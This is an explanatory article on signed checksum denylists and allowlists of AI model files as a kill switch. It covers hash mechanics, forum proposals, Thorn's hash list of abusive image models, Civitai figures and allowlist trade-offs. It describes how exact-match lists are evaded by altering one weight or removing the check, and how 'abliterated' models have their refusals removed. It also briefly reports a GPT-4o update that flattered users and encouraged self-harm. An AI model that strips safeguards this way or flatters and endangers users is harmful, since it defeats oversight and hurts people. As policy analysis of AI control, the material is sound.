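# Shared denylists and allowlists of AI model checksums as a kill switch: design, governance and failure modes

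## What a checksum list is and where the idea comes from

A checksum list for AI models is a signed file of short numbers, each computed from one model, which computers check before they run a model. The list can be a denylist of models that must not run or an allowlist of the only models that may run. People who propose such lists usually want something close to a kill switch, a way to stop a dangerous model on many machines at once after copies of it have spread. Nobody appears to operate a general system like this. The nearest thing in use is a shared list of image models that people built to produce child sexual abuse imagery. The other systems are only proposals, some as short as a forum post.

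### Files, checksums and signatures

A trained AI model is a set of files made up mostly of weights, the numerical values that control the model's output (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). The largest models that anyone can download have more than a trillion weights. To use a model, a program reads the files from disk and copies the weights into the memory of a processor, usually a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI computing). This step, called the load, is the last convenient time for a program to compare the model's exact bytes with a record.

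The comparison relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length, called a checksum or hash. A common one, SHA-256, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same checksum. If a single bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the checksum change, so the old and new checksums look unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to build a file that has a given checksum. With SHA-256, blind search would take around 2^256 attempts, and finding any two files that share a checksum would still take around 2^128.

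So a match shows, for practical purposes, that the file is the listed file. A mismatch shows only that the file differs from the listed one somewhere, perhaps in one weight out of a trillion with no effect on what the model can do.

Machines also need to tell a genuine list from a forged one, which they can do with digital signatures. The maintainer, the body that decides what goes on the list, uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the list's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the list, but cannot produce a valid signature for a different list. A machine with the public key built in can accept the list from any server, or from a memory stick, because a tampered copy would fail the check.

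Personal computers already do something similar when they start. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites Secure Boot, a common feature that checks the signature on a computer's firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware) and stops the computer from starting if the firmware is not authentic. This is much easier than checking AI models, because Secure Boot covers a small amount of software from a few known manufacturers, whereas anybody with a modest budget can produce a new AI model by altering an old one.

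### One load, step by step

An enforcement point is a component of a server that compares models with the list. It could sit in the software that runs the model, in the GPU's driver or in the chip. When someone tells a server with an enforcement point to load a model, the sequence is as follows.

1. The enforcement point reads the model's files and computes the checksum, h. A large model usually comes in several files, in which case the list needs a checksum for each file or one computed over the whole set.
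2. It verifies the maintainer's signature on its copy of the list, and checks that the copy is still current. If it has no valid, current list, the outcome depends on a choice that the designers made beforehand: a fail-open machine runs the model anyway and a fail-closed machine refuses it.
3. It looks h up. Under a denylist D the model may run only if h is not in D. Under an allowlist A it may run only if h is in A.
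4. It lets the weights through to the processor, or it returns an error.

A million SHA-256 checksums fill 32 megabytes, and a program can search them for a match in well under a second. Computing a model's checksum is slower because the function has to process every byte. At an assumed 2 gigabytes a second, a one-terabyte model takes a little over eight minutes, though parallel hashing can shorten that.

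If someone changes one weight in a model on the denylist and loads it again, the new checksum is not in D, so the model runs. An allowlist would block the altered copy, but it would also block every harmless model that the maintainer had not approved.

Ordinary software does not seem to contain even the first half of this sequence. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines how programs load models that are unsafe to open, and traces the conditions between a model's name and the command that loads it. In the code patterns it covers, those conditions concern which model to load, whether a stored copy exists or whether to download one. None validates the model's identity, so anyone who wanted to use a checksum list would have to add that check.

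### What "kill switch" can mean

A check at load time stops only new loads of a model, whereas the phrase "kill switch" suggests that the model stops everywhere when someone presses a button.

A copy that is already running is held in the processor's memory and no longer depends on the file. If a server loads a model on 1 March, the maintainer lists the model on 5 March, and the operator next restarts the server in June, the listing has no effect on that copy until the restart. To stop it sooner, the enforcement point would have to recheck running models whenever a new list arrived and shut down any that matched. This need not take much computation, since the enforcement point could keep the checksum from the original load and look it up again. But somebody has to build it in, and it is harder to persuade operators to accept a service that can shut down while in use than one that can only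 be blocked from starting.

Listing a model's checksum has no effect on machines that never check the list, including those with no enforcement point and those whose owners have removed it or block the updates. Listing also doesn't delete the file, so its owner can still copy it to another machine. A checksum list therefore works as a kill switch only to the extent that machines take part, and most versions of the idea depend heavily on the list being shared.

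### Why the idea is aimed at open-weight models

A company that keeps its model on its own servers needs no list, because it can withdraw the model itself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than three million times a month from one hosting site. OpenAI could stop supporting the model, but it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. The definition that NTIA, the US government's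 telecommunications and information agency, uses for such models also depends on whether the public can download the weights from the internet or obtain them by other means.

Developers who release a model's weights lose their other controls as well as the ability to recall it. A user who has the weights can switch off any filter that came with them. Further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained for this purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for advanced open-weight models, urges developers to respond by building safeguards into the weights themselves, but acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage and technically demanding.

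If the developer cannot act and the model cannot reliably protect itself, the remaining places to intervene are those a model passes through before it is used. MacCarthy, approaching the problem through law, argues that mandatory safety reviews would be toothless without a ban on models that fail them, and so "some method must be found" to restrict dangerous open-weight models. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng making the standard objection that published weights travel around the world in minutes and a US ban would stop only law-abiding users. He answers that most people get weights from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. In his view, a ban would push a dangerous model underground, and ordinary companies would not use it there. He accepts that facilities outside US jurisdiction are a real gap,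 and looks to cooperation with China to close it.

MacCarthy does not specify the method. A checksum list is an obvious candidate, since a platform needs to know which files a ban covers. But the thousands of retrained models would be hard to cover with a list. People want a recall because models can be freely modified, and every modified copy has a new checksum.

### Three proposals, 2023 to 2026

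The idea took shape mostly on internet forums, starting with a proposal to control hardware rather than with lists. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* (porby, 2023) was posted in June 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk. It notes that NVIDIA sells most of the hardware that matters for AI and already uses the licence terms of its drivers to steer data centres towards its more expensive products, and it proposes that regulators build on this. AI hardware would run only signed drivers and would disable itself unless it received a periodic "green light" from a regulator. The regulator would withhold the signal from owners who could not document where their chips came from or who refused an inspection.

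This scheme does not identify models. The regulator licenses the chip and relies on people visiting at short notice to find out what it is doing. The author acknowledges that a very capable adversary with physical access to the hardware will eventually defeat the scheme, and that it does nothing about computing spread over many consumer machines. One reader objected that hardware that needs a regulator's permission to run would fail in facilities that keep their computers off the internet for good reasons, and that whoever controls the signal would hold a kill switch over critical infrastructure. Others in the thread answered the first objection by pointing out that staff can carry the permission in by hand as a small signed file. The second objection is about who holds power, and better cryptography does not resolve it.

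Lists appeared in 2025, in a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum. Under the proposal, governments would make GPU manufacturers maintain "robust blacklists" of bad AI models and deliver them through firmware updates. If bad models became so numerous that blacklists were useless, the manufacturers would switch to whitelists. (Blacklist and whitelist are older words for denylist and allowlist.) The proposal compares the whitelist stage to Apple's App Store, with the manufacturer approving each model and taking a commission of up to 15 to 30 per cent on paid ones. In the fullest version, GPUs would work only while connected to a central server, possibly under an international agency, and old GPUs would stop working after a deadline for owners to replace them.

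This proposal is the first to describe a list of models that is updated remotely and enforced on the hardware. It does not explain how a GPU would recognise a listed model, what would happen to a modified copy, or what test would determine whether a model is bad.

A commenter objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a model is safe after its release, let alone before. The commenter added that blacklists of software and websites have historically been easy to circumvent, and that nearly all the reasons seemed likely to apply to AI models too. The author replied that antivirus programs, which combine lists with heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious software), are effective, and that partial protection for GPUs would be better than none because it would deter some attackers and slow others down.

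This reply has some merit. Many worthwhile controls stop only careless and lazy people, who may be most of the problem. But the author's antivirus comparison unintentionally supports a system that can recognise altered models, because antivirus heuristics are there to catch malware that the exact list misses. Such a system is much harder to build than a list of checksums. Whether partial protection is better than none also depends on its drawbacks, including the risk that somebody misuses a mechanism for blocking software on every GPU. The author may have recognised the difficulty. Later in the discussion, after noting that people quickly broke the software restrictions on iPhones and games consoles, the author turned to a far more drastic plan, under which all GPUs would be in clouds controlled by international scientists.

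The 2026 LessWrong post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that a GPU would refuse to load a model unless it came with a certificate of compliance with a safety standard. The author compares this to HTTPS, the system behind secure web connections, in which certificate authorities vouch for websites and browsers check the certificates. The check would go into CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for running programs on its GPUs. Since new GPUs tend to need recent versions of CUDA, the author expects that the most demanding future models would run efficiently only on hardware that checks certificates, though clusters of older GPUs would remain a slower and more expensive way to avoid the check.

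The post is more useful for its list of open questions than for its design. It asks who would issue the certificates, why NVIDIA would agree to restrict what its customers can run, and what a certificate would certify, given that engineers know how to encrypt data reliably but nobody can yet establish that a model is safe. Without a safety test, the post suggests certifying that a model is the original, as its developer published it, and refusing all variants. The scheme would then be an allowlist of exact models, for which checksums would be enough. It would also shut out researchers and hobbyists with harmless variants, so the post would apply it only to powerful models, for instance those at or above ASL-3, a tier in the AI company Anthropic's safety policy. The post doesn't address how a machine would work out how capable an unknown model is, which it would have to do before deciding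 whether the file needs a certificate.

In the comments, one reader pointed to Apple's chips, which block software that Apple has not signed, as evidence that such restrictions can hold up for years, but warned that NVIDIA's equivalent technology has had far less testing. Another linked to a scheme in which advanced chips would compute a checksum of a model's weights before running them and refuse any model whose owner had not published its weights openly. Its author fears secret AI in the hands of a few more than open AI in the hands of many. The scheme uses nearly the same mechanism as the proposal under discussion, but its policy is close to the reverse, so the phrase "the checksum proposal" can be ambiguous.

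### Off-switches for chips, and scanners for files

A model list is easy to confuse with a chip off-switch, of which porby's green light is an early example. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a more careful version called Offline Licensing, which is meant to prevent unregulated training of dangerous new models. Its designers think a firmware update could add it to some existing AI chips within a year. "Plan A", a proposed agreement between the United States and China, goes further. According to the July 2026 essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chips in data centres would eventually carry software that let either government halt their work at any time. The plan would also end the training of new open-weight models after 2030, but it does not include a search for existing copies.

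A model list can stop one model on every machine that checks for it, without affecting other work. An off-switch stops everything running on a chip, so a government that used off-switches to stop one model would have to know which chips were running it and would halt any other work on them too. However, an off-switch still works if someone alters the model's weights, which is enough to evade a list that relies on exact matches.

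The idea of hardware that runs only approved software appears in the literature on treaties. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe protected environments on chips that could run only code both parties had agreed to, so that the parties could securely test each other's models. They judge that the great majority of the mechanisms they survey need years of research before anyone could use them.

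Scanners, the other related technique, look for malicious code. Some model formats can carry program instructions along with the weights, and opening such a file can give an attacker control of the computer. The defences are often called allowlists, which can be confusing. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the example of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, which has a mode that accepts only tensors (arrays of numbers) from a file. That is an allowlist of kinds of content, and it works the same way whichever model the numbers make up.

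Such tools also raise false alarms. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) discusses a non-malicious model that several scanners flagged. One of them, Fickling, flagged a popular AI library because it is not part of the programming language's standard library. Another flagged a network call that came from supporting software, not from the model. An exact checksum match would not produce these errors. A scanner also can't replace a model list, because even a perfect scanner will let through a model that gives excellent help with a cyberattack if its file contains only weights and no malicious code.

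Signed models are closer to the idea. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that systems verify a signature each time a model changes hands and reject unsigned or non-compliant files before they run. It would also tie each derivative (a model made from another) to the verified state of its predecessor. This is technically close to an allowlist, but a company that verifies signatures wants the check to work because it protects the company against swapped or corrupted files. A kill switch has to work even on machines whose owners may want to run the model and therefore have reason to remove the check.

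## A working example: the shared list of abusive image models

Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, keeps a denylist of AI models that produce images of such abuse. The list is far more modest than the forum proposals because it covers only one kind of model and no chip or driver enforces it. But at least one company has used it, and the model-sharing site Civitai has reported figures from a similar list of its own, so there is some evidence about how blocking models by checksum works in practice.

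### Which models belong on the list

Thorn wrote the guidelines *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with staff from Civitai, Hugging Face, Stability AI and several other organisations. The guidelines sort image and video models by their tendency to produce abuse imagery. Category 1 models cannot produce it. Category 2 covers models that produce it when a user explicitly asks (2a), models that produce it inadvertently (2b) and models that somebody has optimised to produce it (2c).

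The category determines what a hosting site should do. The site should take down a 2a or 2b model until it has safeguards. If nobody can add them, the site can offer the model only on its own servers, where it can filter requests and users cannot download the weights. The site should remove a 2c model permanently. If a 2c model's cryptographic hash is known, Thorn advises sites to search for files with the same hash and remove them.

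Thorn supplies its dataset of hashes on request, and warns that it covers only a subset of existing models. The guidelines describe the entries as Category 2 models, whereas Invoke, an image-generation company that used the list, describes them as models verified to be optimised for abuse imagery, which means 2c only. The difference matters because a list that included 2a models could block popular image models that most people use lawfully. Invoke's description is more recent and fits the advice to remove only 2c models permanently, so it is probably the more accurate account of what the list contains in practice.

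Because the matching is exact, false matches are hardly a concern, but whoever classifies a model could get it wrong, and that error would reach every company that relies on the list. The guidelines recommend that companies keep people involved in automated moderation decisions and offer an accessible way to appeal. Exact matching also misses altered copies, which is one reason researchers have tried to detect harmful adapters (small files that specialise a base model) from their weights.

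### Invoke and the shared list

Invoke offered its software as a paid service on its own servers and as an open-source program that people install on their own computers. In Thorn's *Three-Month Progress Report #2* (2024), Invoke said that both products blocked uploads of models on Thorn's list. Portnoff (2025), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, adds that Invoke rechecked the models already on its hosted service whenever Thorn extended the list. Without the recheck, a model that a customer uploaded before Thorn listed it would have stayed in use.

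*Safety by Design*, the first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), records no prevented uploads and no removals on Invoke's hosted service up to April 2025. Invoke said that no user had ever tried to upload a listed model there. Over the same period, however, it detected 3,302 prompts on the service that broke its rules on child sexual exploitation, and reported them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports.

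Those users may have turned to ordinary models, or to abusive ones that Thorn had not listed. People who had a specialised model may also have preferred to run it at home rather than through a company that monitored their prompts. Invoke's count could be zero for any of these reasons, so it doesn't show whether the list deterred people or was irrelevant to them.

The open-source program is closer to what advocates of a kill switch have in mind, because it ran the check on the user's own machine. Copies of the program did not send usage data back to Invoke, so nobody can count how often the check blocked a model. Counting blocks would have required the program to report which models people tried to load, and many users would have disliked that for reasons unrelated to abuse. Users can also remove the check by editing the source code, and Invoke acknowledged that people used the program in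 ways it could not fully control.

The hosted service closed in October 2025, when Invoke's founders joined Adobe. According to Invoke's *Hosted Service Discontinued*, community maintainers have taken over the open-source project.

It is hard to tell who else uses Thorn's list. Eleven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have committed to Thorn's child-safety principles, but only Invoke names the list in the annual report's section on harmful models. Others may use it without saying so, since Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred Thorn to their own transparency reports instead of answering in detail. Hugging Face helped write the guidelines but is not one of the eleven, so the progress reports don't cover its practice.

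### Civitai, from report to block

Civitai hosts image models made by other people. Its hash list is internal, and the process of adding an entry usually starts with a user.

To report a model they believe produces abuse imagery, users fill in a longer form than the one for reporting an image. The form requires evidence of what the model can do, such as timestamps and metadata, and evidence that this model generated the offending content. The second requirement makes it harder to get someone's model removed by attaching an image from elsewhere. Once Civitai has verified the problem, it removes access to the model and adds the model's hash to the list. The site then automatically refuses uploads of the same file. A daily job also checks all models already on the site against the list, so an identical copy under another name should last about a day at most after the listing.

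Civitai does not list every problematic model. It has returned some with mitigations and restricts others to its own servers. Its moderators find stylised and anime-style characters especially hard to judge and pass difficult cases to a senior team.

The main weakness is at the start of the process. Civitai reviews the images, tags and other descriptive material that come with a model, but Portnoff and Simpson found that by April 2025 it had not begun to test what new models could generate before hosting them, and had not tested the models it already hosted. Civitai blamed a lack of automated tools for assessing models. It had experimented with running set prompts through models on dedicated GPUs and scanning the results, but lacked the hardware to do this for the whole site. It expected to launch a trial version later in 2025.

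Without such testing, a new abusive model stays available until somebody notices it, gathers evidence and files a report. Listing the model then blocks the next upload, but people may already have downloaded copies. Civitai told Thorn that its approach might delay detection. Thorn's *Safety by Design*, an October 2025 review of the initiative's first year, found that hosting sites were not consistently evaluating models before accepting them.

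### What the figures show

Civitai's figures come from three progress reports. The October 2024 figures for uploads and removals are from a summary by Thorn (2025). All the numbers except the monthly rate appear to be running totals since Civitai joined the initiative in April 2024.

| What Civitai counted | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts to upload a model optimised for abuse imagery | over 400 | no figure | 380 |
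| Optimised models removed after the site had hosted them | 5–10 "problematic" models a month | 183 | 258 |
| Models taken down as capable of abuse imagery | – | 198 | 282 |
| Of those, returned with mitigations | – | 15 | 15 |
| User reports about models | over 2,000 models reported | 11,048 | 13,156 |

The first row is odd because a running total should not fall. Portnoff notes that Civitai had no figure for January because it was changing how it tracked blocked uploads, so the 380 may have been counted differently. The numbers support little more precision than "several hundred in the first year".

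The removals are also hard to track over time. At 5 to 10 models a month, Civitai would have removed perhaps 60 by October 2024, but by January the total was 183. The site may have started to look harder, or the October rate may have counted something narrower. The 258 optimised models probably overlap with the 282 capable ones, so adding the two figures would be a mistake. In January the number of optimised models removed equalled the number of capable models taken down minus the 15 that came back (198 − 15 = 183), but the April figures did not fit this pattern.

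Civitai's figures on blocked uploads suggest that people try to upload exact copies of removed models often enough to justify a simple check against a list of checksums, even though changing one weight is enough to get past it. But the figures are counts of attempts, so one persistent user could account for many of them. They also leave out anyone who altered the file and got through.

All of this information comes from the companies themselves, through surveys and some follow-up interviews, and Thorn did not independently confirm or audit it. The statement that Invoke had no outstanding gaps in blocking harmful models means only that its answers matched its commitments. Thorn has since moved to annual reports from companies that choose to take part, and no figures for the period after April 2025 appear to be public.

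The figures also do not measure how much abuse the lists prevented. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks abuse imagery, found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. This suggests that removing a few hundred models from one site has not been enough to reverse the growth. Blocking models may still have helped, because the total could have been higher without it, and the number of images found also depends on how hard people look.

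### Why dangerous general-purpose models would be harder

The most obvious advantage in Thorn's case is that the material these models produce is illegal. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* notes that US federal law bars producing and distributing child sexual abuse material. British law also covers the models, according to Mediafax's *Mii de imagini generate de AI cu abuzuri asupra copiilor*, a 2026 news report that draws on The Guardian. It forbids adapting an AI model to produce such material or distributing one made for it, and developing one can lead to up to five years in prison. A company that removes a listed model is therefore unlikely to face a serious argument that its customers had a right to it. There is no comparable agreement about other kinds of models, such as a language model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.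 Its maker may have released it lawfully, and some of the people who want it repair those flaws.

Companies are also unusually united on this issue. Competitors that disagree about whether to release model weights have signed the same child-safety principles. Hosting sites do not want abusive models on their servers, so they have no reason to remove the check.

Specialisation is probably the most important difference. A 2c model exists to produce illegal images, so blocking it has almost no effect on lawful users. Most general-purpose models that people worry about would be closer to 2a, because they can do something harmful on request as well as many useful things. Thorn invites readers to consider applying its recommendations to other harms, including terrorism and disinformation, but a permanent ban on 2c models doesn't transfer easily to fields that have almost no models of that kind.

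Laws on handling abuse imagery, however, restrict who can test whether a model produces it, and Thorn has called for public-private partnerships to make lawful testing possible. A model's purpose can also be hard to establish. Invoke said it could not reliably distinguish a model built to "nudify" people (turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes) from one that was merely capable of it, because it lacked context such as how the maker had advertised the model. Since the purpose cannot be determined from the file alone, someone has to investigate the model before its hash is useful.

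Civitai's treatment of a popular family of image models gives some idea of what would happen with general-purpose models. Researchers had confirmed that the base model and its derivatives could produce abuse imagery, but the site did not ban the whole family. It added mitigations to the versions on its own servers, and in April 2025 it was still testing ways to extend them to the downloadable versions. An open-weight language model would pose the same problem on a larger scale, because its developer could not recall the old version or stop people from retraining a safer one to remove its safeguards.

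## Choosing between a denylist and an allowlist

Thorn and Civitai both chose denylists. An allowlist could use the same checksums, signatures and enforcement points, and it would give the same result for any model that the maintainer has already judged. But the maintainer has not judged most models, and those run under a denylist and stay blocked under an allowlist.

| | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
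| New model | Runs at once | Waits for approval |
| Modified copy of a dangerous model | Runs, because its checksum is new | Blocked |
| Modified copy of a harmless model | Runs | Blocked until approved |
| Private or research model | Runs without anyone else knowing | Owner has to submit it |
| Review workload | Models that attract suspicion | Every model that anyone wants to run |
| Emergency | Maintainer adds an entry | Unapproved models are already blocked; maintainer removes an approved one |
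| Maintainer's power | Can forbid models by naming them | Can block any model by not approving it |
| Effect of a missing entry | A dangerous model runs | A harmless model is blocked |

An allowlist would burden the owners of private models most. A hospital that trained a model on its own records would have to submit a checksum, and probably the weights too, since a reviewer can't determine what a model can do from its checksum. An allowlist could also interrupt training. A model's weights change at every training step, and developers save copies during training so that they can resume after a crash. Each saved copy has a new checksum, so if the allowlist covered every load, researchers would need permission to resume their own training runs.

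An allowlist stops an unknown model from starting, but it has little advantage over a denylist in an emergency if the maintainer approved the model and later found it to be dangerous. Removing the model from an allowlist takes one change, as does adding it to a denylist, and the change has to reach the same machines. An allowlist also slows the response if the remedy is a new model, such as a corrected version of the old one.

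A maintainer with a denylist has to name a model to block it, which gives the developer a decision to appeal against. With an allowlist, the maintainer can block a model by leaving an application unanswered, and could keep out a rival's products this way. An empty denylist published by mistake would remove the protection, while an empty allowlist would stop every AI service that enforces it.

### How many models there are to review

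Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The platform's August report had counted 2.96 million, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), so the total was growing by roughly 3,000 models a day. Reviewing each new model for just half an hour would take 1,500 hours a day, or nearly 190 people working eight-hour days with no weekends. If each review took a week of work, which is still short for a serious safety evaluation, it would take 15,000 people. Neither figure includes the three million models already on the site or the private ones that never appear on a public site.

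Many of these models are derivatives. In its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face also found 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000, but it may be counting copies on other sites as well.

If an allowlist automatically approved every derivative of an approved model, it would also approve derivatives made specifically to remove the parent's safeguards. Of the top 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list in late October, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. ("Abliterated" means that a model's weights have been edited so that it stops refusing requests.) One of the four, built on Qwen3.8-27B, had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for the original.

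### A break-even rule

A small calculation shows when refusal by default is worth its cost. Suppose that an unlisted model is dangerous with probability p and does D dollars of harm if it runs, and that holding back a harmless model for review costs its users B dollars. If unlisted models run by default, the expected loss per model is pD. If machines refuse them by default, it is (1 − p)B. Refusal is therefore the cheaper default when

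pD > (1 − p)B, which is the same as D > B(1 − p)/p.

If p is 1 in 10,000 and B is $5,000, then (1 − p)/p is 9,999 and the break-even D is about $50 million. If a typical dangerous model would do more harm than that, refusal is the better choice. Both inputs are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured either.

The assumed p may well be too high. With 3,000 new models a day, it implies about 110 dangerous ones a year on Hugging Face alone. If the true number were closer to one a year, p would be about 1 in a million and the break-even D would be $5 billion.

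People who fear a catastrophe will reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Someone who thinks one model could do $1 trillion of harm should prefer refusal unless p is below about 5 in a billion, and it would be hard to find evidence that p is that small. So the rule won't settle the dispute between people who expect catastrophes and people who don't, but it does show which numbers they disagree about.

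The calculation also assumes that every unlisted model has the same p, which is false. At an average p of 1 in 10,000, about 320 of the models on Hugging Face would be dangerous. If those were all among the 3,000 most capable, p within that group would be about 1 in 9. Even if delaying such a model cost $1 million, refusing it would be worthwhile for any D above roughly $8.4 million. Refusing any other model would never be worthwhile, because none of them would be dangerous. This is the main argument for applying an allowlist to only some models.

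The rule also simplifies by assuming that the maintainer never adds anything to a denylist. In practice, the maintainer could list a dangerous model once the harm became visible. If the harm would build up evenly over a year and a listing stopped it after a week, refusal by default would prevent only the first week's harm, about 2 per cent of the total. With the original figures, the break-even D then rises to about $2.6 billion. A denylist is therefore a reasonable response to slow, repeated harms if a listing stops the model, which altered copies make doubtful. It would give little protection against a model that could do most of its damage on the first day.

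### Whether reviewers can tell which models are dangerous

The most important assumption is that reviews reach the right answer. If reviewers approve a dangerous model, refusal by default only postpones the harm. They may also permanently reject a harmless model, which harms its users far more than a delay would.

Both errors fit into the rule. Let s be the share of dangerous models that reviewers catch, f the share of harmless models that they wrongly reject, and L the loss from each wrongful rejection. Refusal by default then pays when

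psD > (1 − p)(B + fL).

With p and B as before and an assumed L of $1 million, the break-even changes as follows.

| Dangerous models caught (s) | Harmless models rejected (f) | Break-even D |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $50 million |
| 50% | 0% | $100 million |
| 50% | 1% | $300 million |
| 10% | 1% | $1.5 billion |

Wrongful rejections have a large effect because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. With f at 1 per cent, reviewers would reject about 100 harmless models for each dangerous one they examined. If s were zero, no D would be large enough, except that the delay itself might give people time to prepare.

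There is little reason to think s is high today. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating AI systems as being in its early stages, and expect that some important properties may remain impossible to verify even if the hardware problems are solved. *Beyond the Binary* reports that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they retrain it, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. It also finds no commonly adopted standard for when an advanced model is too dangerous to release, so one company can release a model that another would withhold. Reviewers would need such a standard to judge models consistently.

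*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how an agreement might prevent AI models from carrying out prohibited research, treats the same difficulty as a reason to prefer an allowlist. It argues that because capabilities are hard to verify, nobody can easily rule out that an unknown model could do such research, so chips should run only approved models. This is a fair criticism of denylists, which depend on somebody recognising the dangerous models, but recognising safe models for an allowlist is no easier. The paper suggests approving models whose developers have filtered the relevant material out of the training data, made the model "unlearn" it, or trained the model to refuse, and testing models to confirm that they can't do the research. Refusal training is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because users can undo it.

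If reviewers can't honestly clear a model, they can approve models on thin evidence or reject nearly everything, which would in effect make the allowlist a ban on new models. A ban might be justified if D were large enough, but its supporters should defend it as a ban, because its benefits would not come from the reviewers' skill.

### What happened when computer security tried allowlists

Computer security practitioners have long experience with the same choice. Antivirus software works mainly as a denylist. An allowlist, which the industry calls application whitelisting, lets a computer run only programs its administrators have approved. NIST, the American standards agency, published the *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015).

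According to the guide, a properly configured allowlist of this kind blocks most malware, including new or custom-made malware that antivirus software has never encountered, because it doesn't have to recognise the malware. It also blocks unlicensed programs and old ones with known security flaws.

The main drawback of an allowlist is the work of keeping it up to date. Approving a program by its checksum is precise, but every update to the program produces a new checksum. If the new checksum is added late, the computer may block the updated program. If nobody removes the old one, the computer will still run the version with the flaw that the update was meant to fix. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that these delays may be a problem for organisations that install updates quickly, and that a product may be unsuitable if people have to switch it off to install security updates. They also expect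 an organisation to need dedicated staff to run the system.

Most products therefore offer alternatives to approving each file individually. An administrator can trust everything from a given publisher, which the computer checks through code signing (the publisher's digital signature on its programs). The list then changes only when an administrator adds a publisher or a publisher replaces its key, but the computer accepts everything that publisher has signed, including old versions with known flaws. Administrators can also designate an "updater", a program whose new files are added to the list automatically, or use a reputation service that rates publishers.

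Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend allowlists for high-security computers, and suggest that ordinary organisations weigh the benefits against the disruption. Allowlists work best on a machine that does the same few jobs every day, such as a public kiosk that runs only a web browser. They call the approach generally "not feasible" for home and small-office computers, because nobody manages those computers centrally. The owner of a general-purpose computer also wants to install new software, and would be approving their own requests.

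App stores let the manufacturer decide what goes on the allowlist. Apple reviews iPhone programs and signs the ones it accepts. A commenter on *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* pointed out that the phone's block on unsigned software has held up for years, so a strict allowlist can work on hundreds of millions of devices. But Apple controls the phone, its operating system and the store, and its reviewers look at finished products from registered developers. On laptops and desktops, where people write and modify their own software, Apple and Microsoft mostly use signatures to decide when to show a warning, which the owner can override.

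GPUs are used more like desktops than phones. Their buyers often want to run models they have made or altered themselves, so an allowlist covering every GPU would face the same conditions in which program allowlists have done worst. A data centre with a few approved models and a full-time security team is much more like a kiosk.

### Mixed designs

Most of the burden of an allowlist comes from models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, so an obvious compromise is to require approval only above some level of capability. Since capability is hard to measure, policymakers often use training compute instead, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90 per cent intervals). The paper cautions that its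 central projections are probably low and that the count will grow at an accelerating rate. Even so, a well-staffed agency could properly review several hundred models, but not three million.

However, a machine can't determine training compute from a file of weights. It can measure the file's size, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* mentions letting every model below a certain size run. This would not affect most users, since models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to news.baeke.info. But size is an imperfect guide to capability, and developers can train a small model to imitate a large one. Derivatives are a problem under either threshold. Requiring a new review for every retrained copy of a reviewed model could give reviewers dozens of new models a day from one popular family, but without that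 requirement, anyone could have a model approved and then retrain it to do something else.

Another compromise applies the allowlist only to large computing clusters, whatever model they run. This exempts home users and most university laboratories, and puts the burden on operators who can afford the staff. It works better for restricting training than for restricting use, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, while one server with eight recent GPUs can hold a model of a trillion weights. A small company could therefore run a refused model on hardware far below any sensible threshold. Even for training, Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large run, and that inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

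Undeclared clusters are another gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers closing it with tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work wherever they are, but says that tamper-proofing faces major technical challenges and serious trade-offs. Despite these gaps, an allowlist for the most capable models on large clusters seems the most defensible mixed design, because it applies where p is highest and where somebody already manages the machines.

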